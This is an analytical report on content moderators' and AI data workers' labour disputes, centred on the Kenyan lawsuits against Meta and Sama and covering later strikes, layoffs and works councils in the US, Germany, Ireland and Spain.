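Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa to Nairobi in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts for Sama. Hellerstein (2023) reports in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that the firm provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Later in 2019, he and more than 100 colleagues threatened to strike for better pay and conditions, *Time* reported in February 2022. Sama dismissed him. Motaung says it was for trying to form a union, according to The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. Sama accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues, and later told the court that the dismissal was lawful.

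No outside lawyer or campaign group seems to have helped the moderators in 2019, so their anger over pay and conditions probably didn't come from professional organisers.

In May 2022, Motaung sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, on behalf of himself and other current and former moderators. A Kenyan law firm, Nzili and Sumbi, and the British campaign group Foxglove supported him. He alleged irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. He also accused the companies of using misleading job advertisements to bring people to Nairobi, which he said amounted to forced labour and human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

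A month later, lawyers for Meta and Sama asked the court to stop Motaung from talking to the press, and about 80 non-profit organisations supported him. Meta also asked to be removed from the case, arguing that it was a foreign company, did no business in Kenya and did not employ Motaung. His lawyers answered that Facebook had millions of users in Kenya, earned advertising revenue there and paid the country's digital service tax.

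In February 2023, Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Ltd t/a Sama & 2 others*. But Motaung still needed permission to deliver the court papers to Meta's offices abroad, and he got it only in January 2024, 20 months after filing the case. Toussaint Nothias of New York University, who has written an overview of the Kenyan lawsuits against Meta, thinks the company challenged the ruling mainly to stall.

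### The closure of the moderation hub

On 10 January 2023, Sama called its moderators to a meeting and told them it would stop moderating content. According to the moderators, Sama said at the meeting that Meta had refused to renew the contract, but wrote in its notice to them that Sama was the one not renewing, because it wanted to concentrate on labelling images and video. About 260 people stood to lose their jobs, according to the moderators' evidence in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a ruling by Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court.

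Sama offered 15 days' pay for each year of service, an extra month's salary, a flight home and a year of wellness support. The moderators said they would get their final pay only if they signed a promise not to criticise the company. Meta moved the work to another outsourcing firm, Majorel. Moderators who applied there said Majorel rejected them because they had worked at Sama, and they alleged that Meta had told Majorel to reject them.

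In March 2023, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, and the group later grew to more than 180. They called the redundancies a sham and said the companies were retaliating for Motaung's lawsuit. Sama replied that it had not singled anyone out because it was abolishing every moderation job. Majorel said that it set its own hiring criteria and that plenty of other people could do the work.

Most of these moderators were foreigners whose permits to stay in Kenya depended on their jobs. Some were Ethiopian refugees who had removed inflammatory posts during the civil war and feared revenge if Kenya deported them. They sued despite these risks, but by then Sama had announced that it would end their jobs, so keeping quiet would not have protected them.

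The court temporarily blocked the layoffs that month. On 2 June, Justice Byram Ongaya extended the moderators' contracts until the end of the case and ordered Meta and Sama to provide proper psychiatric care. He also barred Meta from using Majorel for the same work unless the Sama moderators kept jobs on terms at least as good.

Meta agreed in August to confidential mediation led by Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, but the talks collapsed in October. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of "buying time". In December, the court refused to hold Meta in contempt of its orders.

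### Why a judge treated Meta as the employer

The moderators had contracts with Sama, and Sama agreed that it was their employer. But Ongaya found that Meta was their "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was only its agent.

Ongaya first considered who controlled the work. Meta owned the moderation work, set its rules and provided the digital workspace. It also supervised the moderators through digital tools and used digital measurements of their performance to calculate their pay. Sama recruited and trained them, gave them an office and handled personnel matters. Kenya's Employment Act counts an employer's agent, foreman or manager as an employer, so he could hold both companies responsible.

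He also had to infer the companies' relationship from how they behaved, because they had not shown him the outsourcing contract that divided their responsibilities. Meta or Sama could produce the contract at a trial, and it might show that Sama decided more than he thought.

Meta's lawyer argued that the company had signed no contract with the moderators and had no part in recruiting or dismissing them. Majorel's lawyer added that a court need not infer an employment relationship with one company when another admits to being the employer.

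Under Ongaya's reasoning, workers can use algorithmic management as evidence in court, much as timers and hidden tests can help American data workers show that a platform controls them. The more closely Meta's software timed and scored the moderators, the harder it became to describe Meta as just a customer. But a client could respond by handing its tools to the outsourcing firm, which might weaken the legal argument without changing a moderator's working day.

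### What the Court of Appeal decided

On 20 September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal issued two judgments, one in the moderators' favour and one against them. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the court rejected Meta's attempts to have the claims against it dismissed. It said that whether Meta did business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators were questions of fact for a trial. Both lawsuits could therefore go ahead with Meta as a defendant.

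In the other judgment, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal overturned Ongaya's entire June 2023 ruling. A judge deciding whether to grant temporary orders should ask whether there is a serious case to try and whether the applicants would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The appeal judges said Ongaya had gone much further and in effect written a final judgment before hearing all the evidence. They dismissed the moderators' request for temporary protection, including the psychiatric care and extended contracts.

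Many accounts mention only the first judgment. Nothias, for instance, calls the day a significant blow to Meta and repeats the finding that Meta was the "true employer", without adding that the finding no longer stands. The appeal judges left open whether Meta was the employer.

Their criticism was strongest where Ongaya had relied on thin evidence. He had found that moderation made some of the applicants mentally ill, but he had only one medical report, about a woman with insomnia. Her psychiatrist linked it to her changing sleep hours and recommended day shifts. She said that when she asked for them, Sama gave her only a week. The report was better evidence of harm from a badly run rota than from violent videos or an algorithm. The psychiatric assessments of 144 moderators came three months after the appeal judgments.

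### The union, the petition and the letter to Biden

On 1 May 2023, more than 150 workers met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. They had worked for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, mostly through outsourcing firms. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The vote did not oblige any company to negotiate. Under Kenyan law, an employer has to recognise a union that represents a simple majority of the employees who could join it. The 150 founders came from several firms, and many had lost their jobs or were about to. Former employees can campaign and go to court, but they can't strike.

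In July 2023, former workers on Sama's OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate how technology companies outsource this kind of work and to pass laws protecting the people who do it. They complained about the violent and sexual texts, the lack of psychological support and the sudden end of their contracts. An inquiry could have helped workers at every outsourcing firm, including those who couldn't afford to sue.

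Kenyan data workers next appealed to the United States, where the clients were. In May 2024, 97 of them published an open letter to President Joe Biden while Kenya's president, William Ruto, was visiting Washington. The visit gave them a wider audience than they could have reached by writing to a supervisor in Nairobi. They had worked for companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Scale AI, and described their conditions as "modern day slavery". They asked Biden to make American technology companies respect labour rights abroad, including the right to organise.

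The Data Labelers Association, which launched publicly in early 2025, is for data labellers, including those who work on platforms. Its president is Joan Kinyua, who annotated street images until a company deleted her profile overnight. The association campaigns for fair pay, mental health support and better contracts. It also lets platform workers in Kenya meet each other without relying on a platform's own forum. But like the moderators' union, it can't make a foreign client negotiate.

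### What the workers wanted

The workers' complaints and demands fall into five groups:

| Subject | What they complained about or demanded | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Psychiatric care, adequate support, protection from hazardous content | Both lawsuits, petition, Data Labelers Association |
| Control | Performance targets that they called inhumane | Second lawsuit |
| Pay | Fair and regular pay | Strike threat, both lawsuits, letter to Biden, Data Labelers Association |
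| Contract | Honest job advertisements, reinstatement, an end to secrecy agreements, better job security | Both lawsuits, petition, Data Labelers Association |
| Union rights | Freedom to organise and protection from retaliation | Both lawsuits, letter to Biden |

Most accounts of control by software come from the sworn evidence for the second lawsuit. A moderator from Ethiopia, who had answered an advertisement for call centre agents, described activity codes that showed whether she was at her desk. She said she also had quality scores, a target of 60 seconds or less per item and a quota of 500 to 1,000 items a day. She was told to watch only the first and last 15 seconds of videos.

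These rules were hard to reconcile. At 1,000 items in an eight-hour day, she would have had less than 29 seconds for each, which is shorter than the 30 seconds of video she was supposed to watch. Even 500 items at 60 seconds each would have taken more than eight hours.

But the moderators did not ask the court to change the targets. The Court of Appeal lists eight requests in their petition. Three concerned the redundancies and reinstatement, one concerned unfair pay and one concerned the secrecy agreements. The others sought damages, legal costs and a declaration that the companies had violated the moderators' constitutional rights. Their separate request for temporary orders covered jobs, hiring, retaliation, medical care and immigration, but not timers or scores.

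The petition's wording may understate how much the software bothered the workers. People who are about to lose their jobs have little reason to ask for easier targets, and lawyers choose claims that a court can act on. Even so, most of the complaints would also have made sense if a human supervisor, rather than software, had assigned the posts and timed the work.

The Kenyan workers mostly made what Nedzhvetskaya and Tan call subjection claims, because they objected to their own treatment. Their case supports the idea that trainers organise over harm to themselves, but it gives much less support to the idea that the harm comes from the algorithm.

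The layoffs and legal help explain the timing of the moderators' court action better than the trauma does, though the trauma may explain their anger. They had worked under similar conditions for years before most of them went to court, within about two months of the redundancy notices. By then they also had a lawyer and a campaign group that had already taken up Motaung's case.

### Layoffs and liquidation at Sama

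Sama kept labelling data for Meta after it stopped moderating. Meta paused this work in March 2026, after Sama workers reported seeing private footage from Meta's smart glasses, and then ended the contract, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026). In April, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama said it had tried and failed to persuade the client to keep the work there.

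Shopifreaks, an e-commerce blog, reported that the labellers got six days' notice. In their 2023 lawsuit, the moderators had said the law required at least 30 days' notice of redundancy. If the blog is right, the labellers may have had a similar complaint.

That November, Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, citing lawsuits as a reason, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

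### Whether the lawsuits cost jobs

Sama's explanation is plausible, since years of litigation cost money and could put off new clients. Majorel's lawyer also blamed the courts for job losses, saying the company had dismissed more than 200 people in December 2023 because Ongaya's orders kept it from doing the moderation work it had hired for. Both companies had an interest in blaming the lawsuits, but Majorel's claim is easy to believe because the orders did restrict the work Meta could give it.

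The dates fit Sama's explanation less well. Three years after the moderators sued both companies, Meta was still giving Sama enough work to employ more than 1,100 people. The contract ended soon after the reports about the smart glasses, not after a new court ruling. Those reports were partly about other people's privacy, so they are closer to a product claim than most of the Kenyan complaints are. If the labellers lost their jobs because workers spoke out, the immediate cause was probably the labellers' statements to journalists rather than the moderators' lawsuit.

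Sama's dependence on Meta explains the size of the layoffs better than legal costs do. When Meta left, Sama cut more than a thousand jobs, and seven months later the whole firm was closing. With the same legal bills, a firm might have survived losing one of ten similar-sized clients. But dependence doesn't explain why Meta left, and the legal costs may have made it harder for Sama to recover. We would need Sama's accounts to tell how much each contributed, because a short statement to creditors doesn't separate legal fees from lost revenue.

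The fear of losing jobs may also influence the government. In the opinion article *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has effectively taken Meta's side.

Other commentators see the lawsuits mainly as a way to hold Meta accountable. *How Lawsuits In Kenya Seek to Hold Meta Accountable* (Barrett, 2025) places them among several attempts to make the company answer for harm to users and moderators. So far, the workers have won the right to pursue Meta in a Kenyan court, and their evidence has made the conditions at Sama public. The temporary orders also gave them some protection, at least formally, for more than a year. But neither lawsuit is known to have brought them any compensation.

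### The $1.6 billion claim

Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan human rights group, filed a separate lawsuit against Meta in Kenya in December 2022. Reports sometimes mistakenly attribute the $1.6 billion claim in this case to the moderators. The petitioners allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed after Facebook posts had targeted him. Foxglove (2022) published the petition, which names only Meta, not Sama, as a respondent.

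According to Nothias, these petitioners want a $1.6 billion fund for victims of hateful content. PYMNTS's *Meta’s $1.6B Kenya Court Case Revives Online Safety Debate* also links that amount to their case, but allAfrica's *Courts Push Back On Meta's Legal Strategy* calls the case a $2 billion claim. The higher figure may include a second, smaller fund for harm from sponsored posts, which news reports mentioned when the case began.

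The dismissed moderators asked for far less. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that they wanted 1 million shillings each, then worth less than $8,000, or about $1.4 million for all 183 people. That is less than a thousandth of $1.6 billion. The petition asked for damages under several headings, so the total could be higher, but it is very unlikely to reach $1.6 billion.

The High Court allowed the hate speech case to proceed partly because Facebook's moderation centre was in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. The work that Sama's moderators did there therefore helped people outside the company sue Meta too.

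### The lawsuits after Sama

Neither Motaung's case nor the moderators' dismissal case appears to have reached a final judgment by early December 2026. In March, four years after Motaung filed his case, Nothias wrote that both could proceed to trial. In November, Ngugi (2026) wrote in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the courts were still testing Meta's responsibility.

Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 other former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings. That is 120 million each, or 120 times what Majorel's lawyer said the earlier group wanted. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative.

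Sama's liquidation makes it much more important to establish who employed the moderators. If a court decides that only Sama did, they may win and still recover little, because they would have to claim against what the firm has left. If it decides that Meta was also their employer, they can seek the money from one of the world's richest companies. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, argues that outsourcing leaves workers seeking redress from a contractor while the client benefits. Ngugi reports that the organisation wants compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and stricter rules for outsourcing.

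## Raters and moderators in the United States and Europe

The Kenyan moderators are still trying to get compensation from Meta, but American moderators got some in 2020, when the company was still called Facebook. Raters and moderators in the United States and Europe have also won pay rises, elected works councils and negotiated redundancy terms. They have had much less success when a client wanted to replace them with AI or move their work elsewhere.

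### Facebook's American moderators

In early 2019, moderators employed by the outsourcing firm Accenture in Austin, Texas, used Facebook's internal message board to protest against micromanagement, restrictions on their breaks and their lower status compared with Facebook's own staff. Few data workers can complain in a place where the client's engineers and managers can read what they write. That May, Facebook announced that it would raise the minimum pay of its American moderators from $15 an hour to at least $18. The protest may have helped, but journalists had also published detailed accounts of conditions at another Facebook contractor in February.

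Moderators obtained compensation for psychological harm through a lawsuit. Selena Scola, who had moderated content in California, sued Facebook in September 2018, saying the work had given her PTSD. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to settle for $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Each was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also promised counselling and changes to its review tool, such as playing videos in black and white with the sound off by default.

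Scola sued before the Austin protest, so the protest can't have prompted her case. Her complaint was about the material she reviewed, not how software managed her.

Moderators and Facebook's own employees supported each other publicly in 2020. In June, hundreds of employees stopped work for a day because Facebook had left up a post by President Trump that they thought encouraged violence against protesters. A group of moderators backed them in an open letter, writing that they would have walked out too but could not without risking their income and, in some cases, their right to stay in the country. The letter was largely a complaint about the product, which is unusual for data workers.

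In November, more than 200 moderators and some Facebook employees signed a letter about the moderators' own working conditions during the pandemic. They asked for more work from home, hazard pay, better mental health care and direct employment by Facebook. Facebook had relied more on AI at the start of the pandemic, and they said this had failed because software couldn't recognise satire or react quickly enough to posts about self-harm.

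The employees' signatures made it harder for Facebook to treat the letter as a contractor's staffing problem, and probably got it more attention. The employees had little to gain, since the letter demanded hazard pay and direct employment for the moderators. But they did not stop work over these demands, so the letter did Facebook little harm beyond bad publicity. Facebook replied that most of its moderators were already working from home and had access to support, and it kept outsourcing the work. Without a similar letter signed only by moderators, it is hard to tell how much the employees' names added.

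In 2020, moderators at Wipro, another of Facebook's American contractors, also asked for the same pay as Facebook's own staff. The Communications Workers of America supported them, but some of the moderators left after what they described as retaliation.

### Google's raters

The Alphabet Workers Union admits contractors as well as Google employees. It can campaign and file legal complaints for raters straight away, but it generally must win a majority vote among a particular group of workers before their employer has to negotiate with it.

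In 2019, Google set minimum standards for its American contractors, including pay of $15 an hour and health insurance. Raters at RaterLabs, a company owned by Appen, earned as little as $10 an hour. Most didn't qualify for the benefits because RaterLabs capped their weekly hours. The raters campaigned with the union, and in January 2023 their pay rose to between $14 and $14.50. An extra $4 an hour comes to $5,408 a year for someone working 26 hours a week. Many American employers were short of staff and raising wages at the time, so the campaign may not fully explain the increase.

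A year later, Google told Appen that it would end the contract in March 2024, and about 2,000 American raters stood to lose their work. Google said it was trying to make its supplier arrangements more efficient. When the contract ended, the raters would have had their higher pay for less than 15 months.

Ed Stackhouse, a rater for the same company, warned members of Congress in a May 2023 letter that raters had too little time to check the answers of Google's chatbot, which could make the chatbot dangerous. The time limits affected the raters, but Stackhouse stressed the risk to the public. In the union's later survey of data workers, 74% of respondents were concerned that AI would help spread disinformation, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Raters worry about the product too, though their campaigns have mostly been about pay.

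### Whether Google is a joint employer

Under American labour law, two companies are joint employers if both have enough control over workers' conditions. Both must then negotiate with the workers' union. For raters this would mean bargaining with Google, which pays for the work, as well as with a contractor that can't easily raise wages on its own.

In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for union rights, treated Google as a joint employer of YouTube Music workers in Texas hired by the contractor Cognizant. The workers voted 41 to 0 to unionise, but Google refused to negotiate and challenged the board's decision in court. The workers lost their jobs when Cognizant's contract ended in February 2024. An appeals court later dismissed the case as moot, and Google never had to bargain with them.

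Accenture's team of writers for Google Help eventually had a better result. In August 2023, shortly before a union vote, Google and Accenture decided to cut most of the team. Tahlia Kirk, who trained the team's staff, said workers overseas would take over the work, according to Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023). She thought the companies were trying to prevent the vote, which would be illegal. The remaining workers voted for the union anyway and later won the contract that bans keystroke monitoring.

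### The GlobalLogic layoffs

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, managed around 1,800 people who rated, labelled and trained Google's AI products. Some of them, known as super raters, had specialist knowledge or advanced degrees. Business Standard reported one worker's allegation that GlobalLogic paid the super raters it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while people hired through subcontractors got $18 to $22 for the same work. That $10 gap would come to $20,800 a year for a full-time worker.

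In February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the NLRB. It alleged that GlobalLogic had illegally restricted raters from discussing their pay and had fired one of them for starting conversations about it, according to Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges* (2025).

That summer, GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters. Some thought AI was replacing them, and others suspected retaliation. Ricardo Levario, a former teacher and one of the first super raters, had campaigned for equal pay, according to Gulf News' *Google mass layoff*. At least two workers filed complaints of retaliation. Google replied that the people affected worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not for Google.

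The layoffs alone don't show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would need to know whether GlobalLogic dismissed a higher share of union supporters than of other raters, and whether Google still needed people to do the work.

The raters complained about timers and scores, but their formal demands were mainly for higher wages, equal pay and benefits. American law partly explains this. US employees have a legal right to discuss their pay with each other, so a manager who silences them may break the law, while shortening the time allowed for a task is usually legal. Complaints to the National Labor Relations Board are therefore a poor guide to how much the timers bothered raters.

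A complaint about being replaced is even harder to turn into a legal claim, since American employers can generally replace workers with software. The raters' best argument was that Google still needed them. One rater quoted in Gulf News said raters were "like the lifeguards on the beach", because engineers didn't have time to improve the AI without their feedback.

In 2026, Google's own employees also demanded more job security. On 16 July, members of the Alphabet Workers Union delivered a petition signed by 4,500 employees to the company's California headquarters, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). Dozens of workers also held a rally, where senior software engineer Meghan Day spoke. Union leaders said that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, didn't meet them. The petition is another example of designers protesting over their own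 jobs, but they had an advantage over the raters because Google couldn't respond that they worked for somebody else.

### Works councils in Germany

German workers can elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. The employer must consult it before dismissing anyone, or the dismissal is void. If the employer plans mass layoffs, the council can usually demand a social plan, which sets compensation for the people who lose their jobs. The council can't prevent the employer from closing a department, and only a union can call a strike.

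A moderation firm also needs the works council's agreement to introduce software that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, such as a program that records idle time. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with members from both and a neutral chair decides. This gives moderators a direct way to challenge harm from control, which most American raters lack.

Cengiz Haksöz moderated Facebook posts for Telus in Essen and chaired the board that ran the works council election there. In June 2023, he described his working conditions to a committee of the German parliament. Telus then put him on paid leave and banned him from its premises, saying he had broken his confidentiality agreement. The union ver.di accused Telus of obstructing the election, and a labour court ordered the company to let him return. In July, ver.di's candidates won 80% of the votes and 14 of the 17 seats.

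Workers at TikTok in Berlin and at the outsourcing firm Majorel have also set up works councils. It is unclear how far the three councils have used their rights over software to change moderators' targets, but they at least gave moderators representatives whom management had to consult.

### The TikTok strikes in Berlin

In July 2025, TikTok's moderators in Berlin went on strike because the company planned to close their department. According to Heise's *Berlin*, it was the first strike by a social network's employees in Germany. The plan would cut about 150 jobs in the department and 15 in the live-streaming team, out of 400 in Berlin. TikTok wanted to give the work to AI or external contractors and said this would make it more efficient, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025).

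TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike with the slogan "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!", quoted in the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany*. Their strike is one of the clearest cases of data workers protesting against the harm of being replaced. Sarah Tegge, a moderator, also drew on her knowledge of the work when she told Jacobin that AI couldn't do it well (*Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant*, 2025). The moderators watched 800 to 1,000 videos a day, which leaves 29 to 36 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. They don't seem to have gone on strike over this pace, although it was about as fast as the highest quotas at Sama in Nairobi.

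Moderators could lose their jobs to cheaper workers as well as to AI. In its strike call, published in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), ver.di complained that some of the work would go to contractors with significantly worse working conditions.

The union wanted to negotiate notice periods and severance pay. German unions can strike for an agreement on such terms, but a strike just to reverse the decision to close a department would be legally risky, so the demand for money doesn't mean that the strikers cared less about being replaced. TikTok refused to negotiate a collective agreement, and ver.di called another short strike in September.

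The strikes did not save the department. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that TikTok dismissed the 150 moderators in Germany, along with 300 in the Netherlands and 300 in London.

### London and Dublin

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of London moderators, about a week before they were due to vote on union recognition. Some of the dismissed moderators later took the company to an employment tribunal and accused it of union busting, which TikTok denied. The timing is suspicious, but TikTok was also cutting moderators in countries where no such vote was due.

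TikTok's figures make its software look more complete than it is. According to Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and says automated systems removed over 97% of them. The rest could still be more than 5 million videos. The percentage also excludes videos that moderators reviewed and left up, and doesn't show how often the software was wrong. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years and won't let her own children use the app, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what the software misses.

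On 1 July 2026, TikTok said it planned to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there. Most of the jobs were in the department that handles safety for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. In an open letter, the tech workers' branch of Ireland's Communications Workers' Union warned that TikTok could lose specialists in child abuse, violent extremism and local languages. Like Stackhouse's letter about Google's chatbot, the letter appealed to the public's interest in the work as well as the workers' interest in their jobs.

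The longest Irish dispute is at Covalen, a Dublin outsourcing firm with about 2,000 employees that moderates content and trains AI for Meta. In November 2025, Covalen began to consult staff about redundancies, and more than 300 people eventually lost their jobs. In December, RTÉ reported that the union was also arguing that the firm didn't properly recognise the complex legal work some employees did. Workers went on strike in January 2026 over pay, conditions, redundancy terms and union recognition. The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike* called it the first strike in Ireland's tech sector.

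In March, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside suppliers for moderation. A month later, Covalen told staff that about 720 more jobs were at risk. Workers went on strike again in May, and the union planned two more strike days that month, according to RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins*. The workers also protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters, because Covalen depended on Meta for work. The union wanted to end the "two-tiered treatment" of outsourced workers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action*.

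In the earlier round of redundancies, Covalen had offered workers only the legal minimum. This is two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one extra week, with weekly pay capped at €600 (Communications Workers' Union, *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action*, 2026). Someone with four years' service would get at most €5,400. The union asked for better terms, but Irish employers don't have to recognise a union, and by late May Covalen still had not recognised it.

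### Spain

About 30 current or former TikTok moderators at Majorel in Barcelona are seeking compensation for psychological harm, according to La Brèche's *Face aux contenus traumatisants, les modérateurs de TikTok se rebiffent* (2026). One, a Belgian woman, said she was still taking antidepressants two years after Majorel dismissed her. In April 2025, a worker had already filed a criminal complaint against five directors and board members, accusing the company of failing to prevent risks or warn workers about them.

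Majorel later announced about 770 job cuts in Spain, 356 of them in Barcelona, mostly among TikTok moderators. Unlike Covalen, it had to negotiate with the workers' representatives. In May 2026, two of the five unions on the works council accepted 30 days' pay per year of service, capped at 12 months' pay, according to Eurofound's *Majorel España, Internal restructuring in Spain* (2026). The legal minimum was 20 days' pay per year of service. A worker with four years' service earning €600 a week would get about €10,300, nearly twice the Irish minimum.

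Two other unions rejected the deal. Unions had earlier warned that Majorel might be gradually closing the Spanish operation and moving it elsewhere. The main union that signed admitted that the 12-month cap was unfair to the longest-serving workers, but thought the agreement was best for most staff.

Moderators in Spain have also started to strike, and Data Workers United, a new international network of data workers, cites their first strikes as an inspiration. In February 2026, the union CCOO called a two-day strike at the Barcelona office of TDCX, a Singapore-based outsourcing firm. TDCX was cutting up to 141 of about 270 jobs there because it had lost contracts with TikTok and LinkedIn. The firm mainly does customer service, so some of the strikers may not have been data workers. Eurofound's *TDCX, Internal restructuring in Spain* (2026) mentions the lost contracts but not AI. The dispute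 suggests that a mass layoff can lead to a strike whether or not software is taking over the work.

In April 2025, Telus sent as many as 2,000 moderators home from its Barcelona office after Meta ended their contract, according to Landauro's *Meta's content moderation contractor to cut 2,000 jobs in Barcelona*. The main unions agreed terms for 2,062 redundancies. FIST, a smaller union, instead asked a court to give the workers their jobs back.

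FIST alleges that the layoffs were retaliation. It says more than half of the workers had taken legal action because their pay depended on the language they worked in, and some had also complained of psychological harm. Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court in September 2026 that the reasons for the layoffs were economic. Meta's lawyer called the company's relationship with Telus "purely commercial", according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The judges gave no date for a decision.

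### International alliances

In March 2023, moderators met in Berlin to start an international network. The non-profit Aspiration organised the meeting with Foxglove, ver.di and Superrr, a Berlin organisation that campaigns on technology and society. Such contacts have had practical results. According to the Data Workers' Inquiry, the Telus works council in Essen advised the founders of Kenya's Data Labelers Association and recorded a message for the association's launch.

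Moderators in different countries often work for the same outsourcing firms and face similar opposition. Labor Notes' *TikTok Moderators Fight against Trauma and for a Union* describes allegations of dismissals, intimidation and surveillance at Telus in Turkey and Teleperformance in Colombia. Workers also accused Telus of using a legal loophole to keep them out of a union. The company argued that they were general office workers rather than communications workers, and Turkey's highest administrative court agreed.

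UNI Global Union, a federation of service-industry unions, launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi in April 2025 and coordinates it. The alliance's members include unions from Kenya, Ghana, Turkey, Poland and Colombia. They want realistic quotas, limits on exposure to disturbing material, living wages and secure jobs. UNI depends largely on fees from its member unions, which can call strikes where national law allows.

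More than 100 people attended the opening event of Data Workers United, held online in late November 2026. DAIR and Superrr run the organisation with data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026). Its funding comes from the Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam.

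Over the next two years, Data Workers United wants to offer training and help with labour disputes, and it is considering a global congress in autumn 2027. At the opening event, one participant asked how to organise where no community of workers existed yet, and an experienced worker from Venezuela advised starting to talk to others and collect information. The network could be especially useful to platform workers, who often have no union to join. But it depends on a funder's continued support, and it can't negotiate with an employer as a recognised union can.

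### Law, offices and unions

| Dispute | Legal position | Union | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, United States | Moderators could sue as a group | None led the lawsuit | $52 million settlement |
| RaterLabs, United States | No duty to negotiate | Alphabet Workers Union | Pay rise, then loss of the contract |
| Telus, Essen | Right to elect a works council | ver.di | Elected council |
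| TikTok, Berlin | Works council and right to strike | ver.di | Department closed |
| Covalen, Dublin | Right to strike, but no duty to recognise a union | Communications Workers' Union | No recognition by late May 2026 |
| Majorel, Spain | Duty to negotiate over mass layoffs | Five unions | Redundancy pay above the legal minimum |

The law seems to best explain what kind of gains moderators won. At both Covalen and Majorel, moderators shared offices and had experienced unions, but only Majorel had to negotiate over the layoffs. Two cases can't prove that the law caused this difference, since the firms' finances and the unions' strength also differed. In Berlin, the law gave moderators a works council and a right to strike, but TikTok refused to negotiate a collective agreement.

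Sharing an office probably makes a strike easier to organise. All the strikes described here were at companies with offices. The RaterLabs workers, who worked from home, relied on petitions and publicity instead, and they still won a pay rise.

Established unions brought lawyers, negotiators and experience of running elections, which the Essen moderators needed when Telus banned Haksöz from the building. Ver.di supported workers in both Essen and Berlin, but with very different results. In Essen, Telus had to accept an elected council whether or not it wanted one, while in Berlin, TikTok could close a department despite the council and the strikes.

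None of these advantages gave workers much power over the client's decision to end a contract. Telus's Barcelona office had about 2,000 moderators, several unions and a legal duty to negotiate, but Meta could still take its work away. In response, FIST is arguing that Telus and Meta formed a single corporate network. If the court agrees, Meta may share responsibility for the layoffs; otherwise the moderators can seek a remedy only from Telus, even though they lost their jobs because of Meta's decision.
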